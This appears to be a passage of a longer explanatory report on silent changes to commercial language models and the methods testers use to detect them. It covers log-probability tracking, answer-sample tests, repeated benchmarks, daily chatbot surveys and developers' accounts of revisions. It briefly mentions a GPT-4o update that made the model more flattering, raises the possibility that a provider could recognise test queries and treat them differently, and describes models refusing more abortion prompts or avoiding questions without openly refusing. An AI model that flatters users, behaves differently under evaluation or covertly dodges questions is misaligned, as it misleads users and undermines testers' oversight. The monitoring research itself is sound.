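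The result for identifying prime numbers depends on which numbers the tester picks. The first version of the study used only primes. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so both were guessing. The later version of the study includes 500 composites and still shows a fall in accuracy from 84 to 51 percent. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement, because the critics left out any number with a factor below 30, while the later study included easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version got right because it ends in 0.

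A change in a model's behavior can harm a business as much as a loss of ability. Software that directly ran the code GPT-4 wrote would have broken in June, even though that code had improved.

The study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is weaker evidence about silent revisions because it compared two snapshots with different dates. Only customers using an alias could have moved from one to the other without choosing to. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) nevertheless describes the drop in runnable code as happening without any version change.

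A similar doubt applies to *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tracked GPT models on identical materials-science problems for 18 months. One model's typical error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt in a day, which the paper attributes to an undocumented update on November 20, 2024. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) includes a GPT-4o snapshot with that date in its name among its examples, so the shift may have happened because an alias moved to a new model.

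Benchmarks are expensive to run often. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They also estimate that running a much smaller benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year for one endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Comparing samples of answers

A tester who only wants to know whether a model changed doesn't need questions with right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of answers to the same prompts and test whether they could have come from the same model. They count the positions at which two answers match, and compute

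$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

where each $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matches between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two old answers match at 6 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 4. Then $D$ is 4. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as compression. It could also detect retraining on a subject unrelated to the prompts. When Gao and colleagues retrained a small model on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test that compares simple linguistic features of the text instead of matching it position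 by position.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. (The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints all passed.) Because the test compared each endpoint with Meta's weights rather than with its own earlier answers, it doesn't show whether any provider had changed what it was serving.

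One such test cost less than a dollar. Sending the 25 prompts every hour would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

### A single token

Log probability tracking costs 14 cents a year. Chauvin and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this $N$ times and average each token's log probability.
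3. Do the same in a later period and measure how far the averages have moved.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the endpoint has probably changed.

The measure in the third step is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose only two tokens appear. The first goes from -0.10 to -0.15 and the second from -2.40 to -2.00, which means that the second token's probability rises from about 9 to 13.5 percent. Then $S$ is (0.05 + 0.40)/2, or 0.225.

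One token can be enough to detect a change because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, and therefore its response to almost any prompt. In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of retraining on one conversation. They could also reliably detect the removal of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while comparing answer samples worked only when half the weights were missing.

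The method's main limitation is that it needs access to log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues introduced a method that needs only the output tokens, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, because a small change in the model can then make one of them nearly certain at low temperature. By the temperature formula given earlier, two tied tokens each come up half the time. If a revision raises one token's score by 0.1, its share rises only to 52 percent at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.9 percent at 0.01. To find these prompts, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. The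 tester then stores 50 responses to each of five prompts and compares them with three new responses at each check. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found usable prompts for 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they tried.

| Method | Sent every hour | Cost per year | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Answer samples | 25 prompts, 50-token answers | $146 | 0.67 |
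| Tokens only | 5 prompts, 3 times each | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log probabilities | The letter "x" | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The detection score is the chance that the method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score for the token-only method comes from a later experiment with more models and isn't strictly comparable with the others.

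### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The other three included one on xAI's Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. They found none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself.

They didn't track every endpoint for the whole period, so the rate of changes is more informative than the count. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 14 months. At that rate, they should have seen about six changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which they watched for a combined 6.9 years. If changes are independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3 percent. But OpenAI's true rate could be as high as 0.43 a year, or one change per endpoint every 28 months, and seeing none still wouldn't be very surprising.

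This is good evidence that leading developers don't constantly make large changes to their snapshots. The suspected changes mostly reflect how other companies serve open-weight models. However, the study could cover only models that return log probabilities, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI may leave its older models alone while it adjusts newer ones, and the study didn't look at ChatGPT.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Some of the 37 may not have mattered to users. In one case the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

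The token-only method found changes more often. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight changes, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. They could match one of the eight to a public announcement. In that case, Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model, and customers could have learned this from its changelog.

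These counts cannot test the retail prediction that small cuts in quality outnumber small improvements. The formula for $S$ uses absolute differences, so an improvement and a decline of the same size give the same result. A large difference in output also does not mean a large difference in quality. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed between endpoints.

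### Why the study flagged only large jumps

Repeating a test every hour at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for any monitor, a stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict rule to compare each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. For $S$ to reach 1.0, the listed tokens' probabilities must change by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the example above, with an $S$ of 0.225, would not qualify. Although the method can detect a single step of retraining in the laboratory, the field study could therefore miss much larger changes. Its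 result for OpenAI indicates no sudden, large shifts, but provides little evidence about small ones.

### How many questions a small decline takes

To find out whether quality fell, a tester has to go back to questions with right answers, and small declines take a great many of them. Suppose a model's accuracy goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level, the number of independent questions needed for each version is

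$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 80 to 78 percent takes about 6,500 questions per version, while detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290, because the number of questions needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

A developer could therefore make five two-point cuts, and a tester's chance of catching them would depend on what the tester compared them with.

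| Week | True accuracy | Questions needed to compare with last week | Questions needed to compare with the first score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78% | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 76% | 6,900 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 74% | 7,400 | 770 |
| 4 | 72% | 7,700 | 440 |
| 5 | 70% | 8,100 | 290 |

With 290 questions a week, a tester who always compares with the previous week's score has about a 9 percent chance of detecting each cut, not much higher than the 5 percent rate of false alarms. A tester who always compares with the original score has an 80 percent chance of detecting the total decline by the fifth week. The first tester is like a chatbot user whose impression of quality shifts with the answers, and the second is like a shopper who remembers the price from when they last thought the purchase through.

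The tracking study used the first kind of comparison. Ten changes a week apart, each with an $S$ of 0.3, would never have triggered its rule, even if they all moved the model in the same direction and added up to 3.0. Chauvin and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million responses, so they could look for gradual drift by comparing each endpoint's later responses with its first day's. But harmless changes, such as a gradual move to new chips, would also add up in that comparison.

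### Asking the same questions again

The figures above assume that the tester uses different questions each time. Reusing the same ones reduces the number needed, because a question that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, no longer adds noise. What matters is the share of questions $d$ on which the result flips. For a decline of $\delta$, the tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

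On the medical exam in the 2023 study, 12.2 percent of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June. Detecting a two-point decline would take about 2,400 questions, rather than 6,500, if the same share of results flipped, and about 970 if only 5 percent did.

Some results differ between runs even when nothing has changed. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same opinion questions, 2.8 percent of its answers differed, compared with 7.0 percent for the June version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when two Claude snapshots regraded the same answers from other models, one changed about 5 percent of its verdicts and the other about 15 percent. A tester therefore needs to run the suite at least twice at the start to learn how much an unchanged model varies.

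Comparing individual answers can also reveal changes that the average score does not show. GPT-3.5's score on the medical exam fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9 percent of its answers were different. A student who relied on it for one topic might have found it much better or worse.

### A snapshot tested a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used a stored baseline to test an OpenAI snapshot, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. In September 2025, Facchini asked it 5,400 times whether to invest in the same startup and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same prompts again a year later.

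Founders who had attended an elite university at first got about €17,000 more than those who hadn't, and a year later about €13,000 more. Founders with French names lost their advantage over those with White American names. Taken together, nine such effects changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. A third run five weeks after the second showed no detectable change.

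This suggests that a snapshot from a leading developer can behave differently after a year. It doesn't contradict the tracking study, which ended in 2025 and would have missed small or gradual changes anyway. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) also records behavior changing under an unchanged model identifier. Facchini's evidence is incomplete, however, because the 2025 run didn't record which model the API reported using. The only evidence that it used this snapshot is the program that sent the requests.

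A stored baseline is useful only while the model remains available. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only this one was still available in the same way by the following September.

### One tester can serve many users

A public test of an endpoint can serve everyone who uses it, whereas each supermarket shopper has to notice price changes individually. This weakens the argument from rational inattention. Tracking 189 endpoints every hour would cost about $26 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Occasional accuracy checks are also affordable, since 6,500 short multiple-choice questions would cost about $2.50 at the cost per question implied by Chauvin and colleagues' figures. Running benchmarks every hour is expensive, but a tester needs to do so only to find out exactly when a change happened.

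A tester could sensibly combine the two methods by running a large benchmark once, keeping the answers, and then using the single-token test as an alarm. After an alarm, the tester would rerun the benchmark to see whether quality had fallen. The first benchmark run has to come before the change, since the old version may be unavailable afterward. The tester should also rerun the benchmark every few months in case the model changed too gradually to trigger the alarm.

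Someone still has to run the tests, which takes much more than paying for tokens. University researchers have done much of this work, but their projects often end when they publish. Gao and colleagues mention Artificial Analysis, a firm that monitors the accuracy of commercial endpoints. Businesses test models for their own purposes and have little reason to publish what they find. Every customer would benefit from a public monitor but would prefer that someone else run it.

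Users would also have to act on the results. A law firm warned that an endpoint has changed would still need tests based on its own work to find out whether its contract summaries have become worse.

### Testing an update before accepting it

Chishti and colleagues propose that businesses write down what they require of a model, group their test prompts by the kind of harm a failure could cause, and accept an update only if every group passes. In their example, a company that uses a model to write software requires that more than 95 percent of the model's database code pass, that all structured data follow the correct format, and that there be no security violations. Separate groups prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another.

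Chishti and colleagues ran fixed tests on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and running each three to five times. Results for authentication and database tasks were stable across models, but tasks that required structured data often failed. With Claude Sonnet 4, one database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest a silent infrastructure change, but random variation is at least as likely, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

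Random variation makes strict limits hard to use. If a model passes 96 percent of the time in the long run and the company tests it with 100 prompts, the model would miss the requirement of more than 95 percent in about 37 percent of runs, even if it never changed. A larger suite would help, as would repeating the test before rejecting an update.

A business can test an update in advance only if it controls when the update arrives. *LLM Code Smells* therefore advises programmers to specify a snapshot and to treat a move to a newer one like any other change to their software. A business that uses an alias discovers a problem only after the new model has started answering requests. Even with a snapshot, a business needs to rerun its tests regularly, because the provider can still change the serving software.

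### What a suite leaves out

The single-token test can miss the kind of revision that the retail argument predicts. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, without changing the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. Measuring the length of complete answers would detect them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used trends in answer length to check whether the fixed models in their study of Chatbot Arena votes were still running the same way.

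Benchmarks that test each instruction separately can miss changes in how a model handles combined requests. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's scores on three simple formatting instructions changed by no more than 4 percent between March and June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also combined two of the instructions, asking GPT-4 to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, and performance on this combined request dropped by 24 percent over the same period.

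Part of a model's behavior can also be missing from a single score. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias toward answering yes or no in an ordinary test that reverses the question. But when Huang varied the question, the labels and their order separately, the model showed a strong preference for approving over rejecting. A revision could change that preference without affecting the score on the ordinary test.

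Tests of written answers can miss changes in what a model does. Many businesses now use models as agents, which take actions such as searching files or running programs. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the comparison of answer samples to agents. It records which tool an agent chooses in each situation and tests whether those choices have shifted.

A provider could also recognize test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones.

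Many test suites use a second model to grade the answers, and that model or the software used to reach it can also change. *QuantiBias* (2026) describes regrading 150 answers one day after the first grading. Gemini, one of the two graders, moved 24 of 75 answers to a different category. The likely cause was the program the researchers used to reach Gemini, which had updated itself overnight and begun adding about 520 tokens to each request. If the researchers had been grading new answers, they might have concluded that the model under test had changed.

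*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes that testers keep a set of old answers that people have already graded and regularly mix some of them in with the new ones. The old answers can't change, so if their grades move, the grader has changed.

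## The same questions put to consumer chatbots every day

Tests of programming interfaces don't cover the chat apps most people use, where the user controls neither the model version nor the routing. People also ask these apps sensitive questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39 percent of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections.

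Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tracked chat apps as an ordinary customer sees them. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev put the same questions twice a day to five chatbot configurations: Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max.

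Each configuration scored 40 actions by the last four US administrations, such as the Affordable Care Act, from -5 to +5 for how they would affect Americans over 50 years. A 5 in either direction meant roughly 250,000 lives or 2 percent of national income. Each configuration also rated 15 imaginary reforms, such as 18-year terms for Supreme Court justices, from 1 to 5. Every score came with a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a short comment. The configurations produced 16,500 judgments over the month.

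### Noise, drift and differences between chatbots

The two daily runs used identical prompts in fresh temporary chats, one right after the other, so a difference between them is noise. If a chatbot gives a tax law +3 in the first run and +4 in the second, the difference is one point. Vasilyev averaged these differences over all the items, then did the same for runs on different days, where the differences also include drift, and for different chatbots on the same day.

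| Scores compared | Average difference on presidential actions |
| --- | --- |
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 points (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 points (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 points (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

Except with Mistral, scores changed less over 25 days than they differed between models. Opposite signs for the same action were rare, occurring in 4.3 percent of same-day comparisons between two different configurations. Between the two runs of one chatbot, they occurred in less than 1 percent of cases for the Claude models and almost 4 percent for Gemini.

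Ordinary written answers can vary much more than scores. Vasilyev cites a 2024 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues that examined how three chatbots handled disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Repeating a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53 percent of prompts.

The 25-day figures include noise, so they overstate the drift. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and extending the gap to 25 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14 (again leaving out Mistral). One more day of news can hardly change a verdict on a law from 2010. Vasilyev attributes the first increase mostly to the order of the items, which was the same for both runs on a given day but changed daily. Shuffling the list therefore seems to have moved the scores at least as much as 24 days of real drift did. A third daily run using the previous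 day's order would have separated the two effects.

One abrupt change can also look like gradual drift. Mistral's average difference between two days rose steadily from 0.67 points when they were one day apart to about 1.0 when they were 25 days apart, mostly because of a single change on September 27. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans that date, but half of the pairs ten days apart do, as do all pairs 16 or more days apart, so the average rises as the gap widens. Plotting the scores by date shows the jump.

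### Three changes in a month

Vasilyev found three changes that lasted more than a day and that random variation was unlikely to explain.

| Chatbot and measure | Usual | After or during the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, comment length on actions | 30.8 characters | 89.5 characters |
| Mistral, confidence on actions | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Mistral, average size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
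| Sonnet 5, comment length | 71.0 characters | 82.5 characters |
| Sonnet 5, actions scored zero | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Sonnet 5, average rating of reforms | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| Opus 5 Max, average size of action scores | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| Opus 5 Max, actions scored zero | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Opus 5 Max, confidence on actions | 3.00 | 2.56 |

Mistral's change is the easiest to explain. On September 27, the app's incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving the account to a new version of Vibe that merged two earlier modes. Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe* describes these as Chat, for turn-by-turn conversation, and Work, for handing over longer tasks. The company said in its release notes that it would move accounts in phases from September 14, so this change was partly announced. Mistral's documentation had listed its Magistral models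 for the old Think mode, but it doesn't list a model for the new one. Vasilyev therefore links the new judgments to the migration but can't say which part of the system produced them.

After the migration, Mistral's two daily runs agreed more closely with each other, and its scores for presidential actions moved 40 percent closer to the average of the other four configurations. These changes may be an improvement, but they may also mean that Mistral now makes the same mistakes as the others.

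The evidence about Sonnet 5 comes from an extra question that Vasilyev asked the Claude models each day about their knowledge cutoff, the date after which they know little about the world. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on September 18–21, 23 and 24 it answered the end of August. On those six days its comments were longer, and it rated the reforms as less important and less contested. Vasilyev compared these days with every other possible set of six from the 29 days on which Sonnet gave a consistent answer. Fewer than one set in 10,000 produced as large a gap in comment length.

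That test treats the days as interchangeable, but all six fell within one week, and anything else unusual about that week could have produced the same result. September 22 is better evidence because Sonnet went back to answering "January" that day, its comments and ratings returned to normal, and both shifted again on the 23rd.

Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. The model wasn't Sonnet 5.5, which gave a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared in the app on September 28. The only change might have been a new system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a dated log of the Opus prompt, shows that the company writes the cutoff date into the instructions. If it does the same for Sonnet, a new prompt could have changed both the date and the style of the answers with the same weights.

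Opus 5 was more neutral than usual on five of the seven days from September 15 to 21. Its scores moved toward zero at both effort settings, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared in about twice as many comments. Scores at the two settings moved together almost perfectly, so the cause was probably something the settings shared. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Opus 5 returned to its usual behavior for the rest of the month.

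Vasilyev picked out the five odd days by looking at the scores, so testing only those days would have exaggerated the evidence. The published test compares all nine days before the release with the 21 days from the release onward, and 11 of the 12 measures still differ significantly. If Vasilyev chose the release date as the dividing line after seeing the episode end that day, that choice isn't fully independent of the scores either, but the effects are large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

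Vasilyev says the cause is unknown. Anthropic's log lists versions of the Opus 5 prompt from July 24, October 30 and November 9, so it records no change during the study. A change is still possible, because Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for some kinds of chat. Opus also gave the same cutoff date, May 2026, throughout the month, but this is weak evidence that the model stayed the same, because the date is in its prompt. Preparations for the new release are an obvious possible cause, but only the timing supports this.

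### Would anyone have noticed?

Someone who asked a single question would not have noticed any of these changes, because they would have had nothing to compare the answer with. But a person who asked Opus 5 for a judgment on a random day that month had a one in six chance of picking one of the five unusual days. On those days, about one action in seven scored zero at the Max setting, compared with one in 40 on the other days before the release. A zero with a remark that experts disagree looks like a sensible verdict, so it would not alert the user to a change.

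A regular user had a better chance of noticing the change in Mistral, because its comments suddenly became three times as long, though the drop in confidence was easy to miss. Sonnet's comments grew by only about two words, and the interface gave no sign of the change. To detect it, a user would have had to ask Sonnet about its cutoff on two different days, which few people have any reason to do. Asking Opus the same question would not have revealed its change, which showed only in its judgments.

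Vasilyev advises people to check an important judgment with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. This protects well against relying on one odd answer, but it is a poor way to detect a revision. Opus's scores shrank by 0.8 to 0.9 points on the unusual days, about the same as the normal difference between two chatbots, so a user who compared Opus with Gemini that week would have seen a fairly ordinary disagreement.

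### Longer series of political answers

Two other projects ran for longer. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models almost every day from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, and the bill came to $33,482. They considered testing chat apps, but the apps limited how many questions they could send and adapted answers to earlier chats. Avoiding this would have required new accounts every day. They used programming interfaces instead, and gave three of the models a search tool to imitate a chatbot with internet access.

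Cen and colleagues could separate changes in a model from changes in the news better than Vasilyev could. Eight of their models had no internet access, so campaign events couldn't affect their answers. Some questions, such as the date of the election, also had answers that shouldn't change. The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each day's answer was from that question's average over the whole period.

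Among the models without internet access, answers shifted abruptly on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the October 2 shift has a known cause. The alias for GPT-4o moved from a May snapshot to an August one, and only GPT-4o's answers shifted that day.

The September 3 shift is especially odd because it affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two competitors are unlikely to revise their models on the same day by chance, and the researchers had specified dated snapshots for two of the Claude models. The researchers may have changed something in their own software. The study's Perplexity endpoint also changed on September 3, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. In mid-October, the answers of the search-equipped GPT-4o shifted too. Cen and colleagues suspect that their limit on answer length had cut off more of its replies.

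Most of these shifts were tiny. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares with "It's not possible to accurately predict specific vote percentages". Afterward it usually began with an apology and said it couldn't predict the result with any certainty. The difference wouldn't matter to a voter. Models without internet access also gave answers that varied from day to day, even at a temperature of zero.

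In *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions a week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. Nogueira and colleagues write that the shifts "often" coincided with new releases, which implies that some did not.

In each of the two daily studies, then, one of the three abrupt changes matched a documented event and two remained unexplained. (For Mistral the event was a new interface, not a new model. The Opus episode ended on the day of a release, but the release doesn't explain why it began.)

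Some changes are also brief. *AI Watchman*, a monitoring project that Metaxa helps run, sends models questions about hundreds of social issues every week. Metaxa and Engler report that in September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion and returned to its earlier rate a week later. They don't claim to know why. A researcher who tested once a month could easily have missed both this change and the Opus episode. Models can also avoid a question without openly refusing it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the project's paper, warns that users have more trouble recognizing this kind of refusal.

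### What one customer's record can establish

Vasilyev saw each service only as a single customer would. Mistral moved its accounts in phases, so another subscriber might have received the new system two weeks earlier. Anthropic could have been testing a configuration on a small share of accounts, in which case most Opus users never got the more neutral answers. Using ten accounts in different countries would have helped to distinguish a test from a change for everyone.

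The back-to-back runs also miss variation within a day. On September 28, Sonnet gave the January and August cutoffs at different times, so the version a user got could depend on the hour. Morning and evening runs would have caught more of this.

News probably doesn't explain the three changes, because it should have affected all the chatbots at once. Running the same prompts on a snapshot through the API would also have been useful. If the snapshot's answers had stayed the same while the app's changed, the cause would probably have been specific to the app.

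All the questions in the study are about policy, where a developer may have unusual reasons to make a model more cautious, particularly before an election. Someone using Opus for programming that week may have seen no difference. The questions also have no agreed answers, so Vasilyev can show that Opus became more neutral but not that it became worse. This study therefore can't test the retail prediction about small cuts in quality either.

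Vasilyev's data suggest that apps change more often than endpoints. Three changes in 30 days across four products comes to about nine per product per year, while Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 per endpoint per year. With only three changes, the true rate for apps could be anywhere from about two to 27. The comparison is also biased toward showing more changes in apps, because Chauvin and colleagues counted only large jumps and Anthropic released two new models during Vasilyev's month.

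### Did the developers gain?

Nobody has shown that a developer gained from any of these changes. None of the studies had figures for serving costs, use of the apps or cancellations.

Mistral's longer comments would have cost slightly more to produce on the same model, though the new system may run on a cheaper one. Opus's comments stayed the same length, so Anthropic saved nothing on visible text. It could have saved money if Opus had done less reasoning before answering, but I would expect a company to keep a saving that nobody noticed, and Opus returned to normal on September 22. Response times might have offered a clue, but Vasilyev's published dataset doesn't include them.

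## Developers' own accounts of revisions that went wrong

Vasilyev could only guess why Opus 5 became more neutral for a week, but a developer has records of what it changed and when. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all explained revisions that went wrong. Their accounts include motives, which outside tests can't reveal, but a company that has just upset its users has a strong incentive to present its motives favorably.

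| Motive | Revision | Time in place | Who noticed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving computing or time | Lower default effort in Claude Code (2026) | 34 days | Users |
| Saving computing or time | Two cuts to GPT-5.2's Standard thinking time (2026) | Kept | Unknown |
| Saving computing or time | Prompt telling Claude Code to write less (2026) | 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
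| Pleasing users | More flattering GPT-4o (2025) | About 5 days | Some expert testers, before launch |
| Pleasing users | Goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors (2025–26) | Months | Users and a safety researcher |
| Accident | Three faults on Anthropic's servers (2025) | 8 to 30 days | Users |
| Accident | Claude Code forgetting its own reasoning (2026) | 15 days | Users |
| Accident | Return of old instructions to Grok (July 2025) | 16 hours | Users of X |
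| Unauthorized act | New political instruction in Grok's prompt (May 2025) | A day or less | Users of X |

The retail argument closely fits only revisions that save computing or time, because a store raises a price on purpose and earns more by doing so.

None of these accounts describes a safety revision that went wrong, but a safety revision can also save the developer money. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending many of ChatGPT's sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. OpenAI said that Instant now handled them just as well and replied faster. Faster models are usually also cheaper to run.

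### Less thinking by default

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks, but gave them much faster. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

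Before reversing the change, Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to see, with notices at startup and a selector next to the text box. Most users stayed on medium anyway, though they could have undone the change with one command. Either they liked the faster answers or they didn't think the setting was worth their attention. A developer might therefore profit from users' inattention even when it has announced a revision. In this case, Anthropic restored the old default after some customers complained, which also switched back the users who had done nothing.

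Lower effort also takes less computing, which saves Anthropic money when subscribers pay a flat fee. Anthropic gives speed and users' usage limits as its reasons and doesn't mention its own costs. The change serves all three purposes, so Anthropic's account isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

OpenAI's cuts to thinking time look more like a series of small price rises. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber who never changed the settings lost thinking time in three steps. In September 2025, OpenAI let subscribers choose how long GPT-5 would think and made Standard the default, which was shorter than the Extended setting Plus subscribers had before. It then cut Standard twice in early 2026, and kept both cuts when it restored Extended. OpenAI said it adjusts the default periodically, using experiments to balance quality against speed.

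These steps can't simply be added together, because ChatGPT moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 between them and OpenAI says that thinking times aren't comparable across models. A subscriber in February may have been getting better answers from less thinking. It's also hard to tell whether a model is thinking less or thinking faster. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found that tasks on the Heavy setting took 10 to 15 minutes instead of 30, but didn't know which was the cause.

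OpenAI also made a cut for free users in December 2025, when it stopped ChatGPT from automatically passing some of their questions to a reasoning model. OpenAI said the change would "maximize choice". Users could still select Thinking from a menu, but anyone who never opened the menu lost the extra reasoning. OpenAI did announce this cut, at the end of an entry about the improvements in GPT-5.2.

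### Savings that backfired

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also hold a temporary copy of recent conversations, because processing a long one from the beginning is expensive. That copy expires after an hour without activity. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume.

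A bug made the deletion happen on every later turn instead of once. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and continued tasks without access to its reasons for starting them. After each deletion, the temporary copy no longer matched the conversation, so the servers had to reprocess more of the conversation. The measure was meant to save computing but probably increased it, and Anthropic thinks the reprocessing is why some users hit their limits sooner than they expected.

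Anthropic introduced the brevity instruction on April 16 together with Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction limited the model to 100 words in final responses and 25 words between tool calls, the steps at which it reads a file or runs a command. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. One test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

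This is very close to the invented example of a developer that shortens its answers and loses a little quality, except that Anthropic didn't know about the loss. A store knows exactly how much it has raised the price of cereal, but a developer that hasn't noticed a decline in quality can't deliberately exploit its users' failure to notice it.

At least one of the three Claude Code changes was in effect on 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic couldn't reproduce at first. None of them affected the API, so even a perfect hourly test of Anthropic's endpoints would have missed them.

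### An update that looked good in every test

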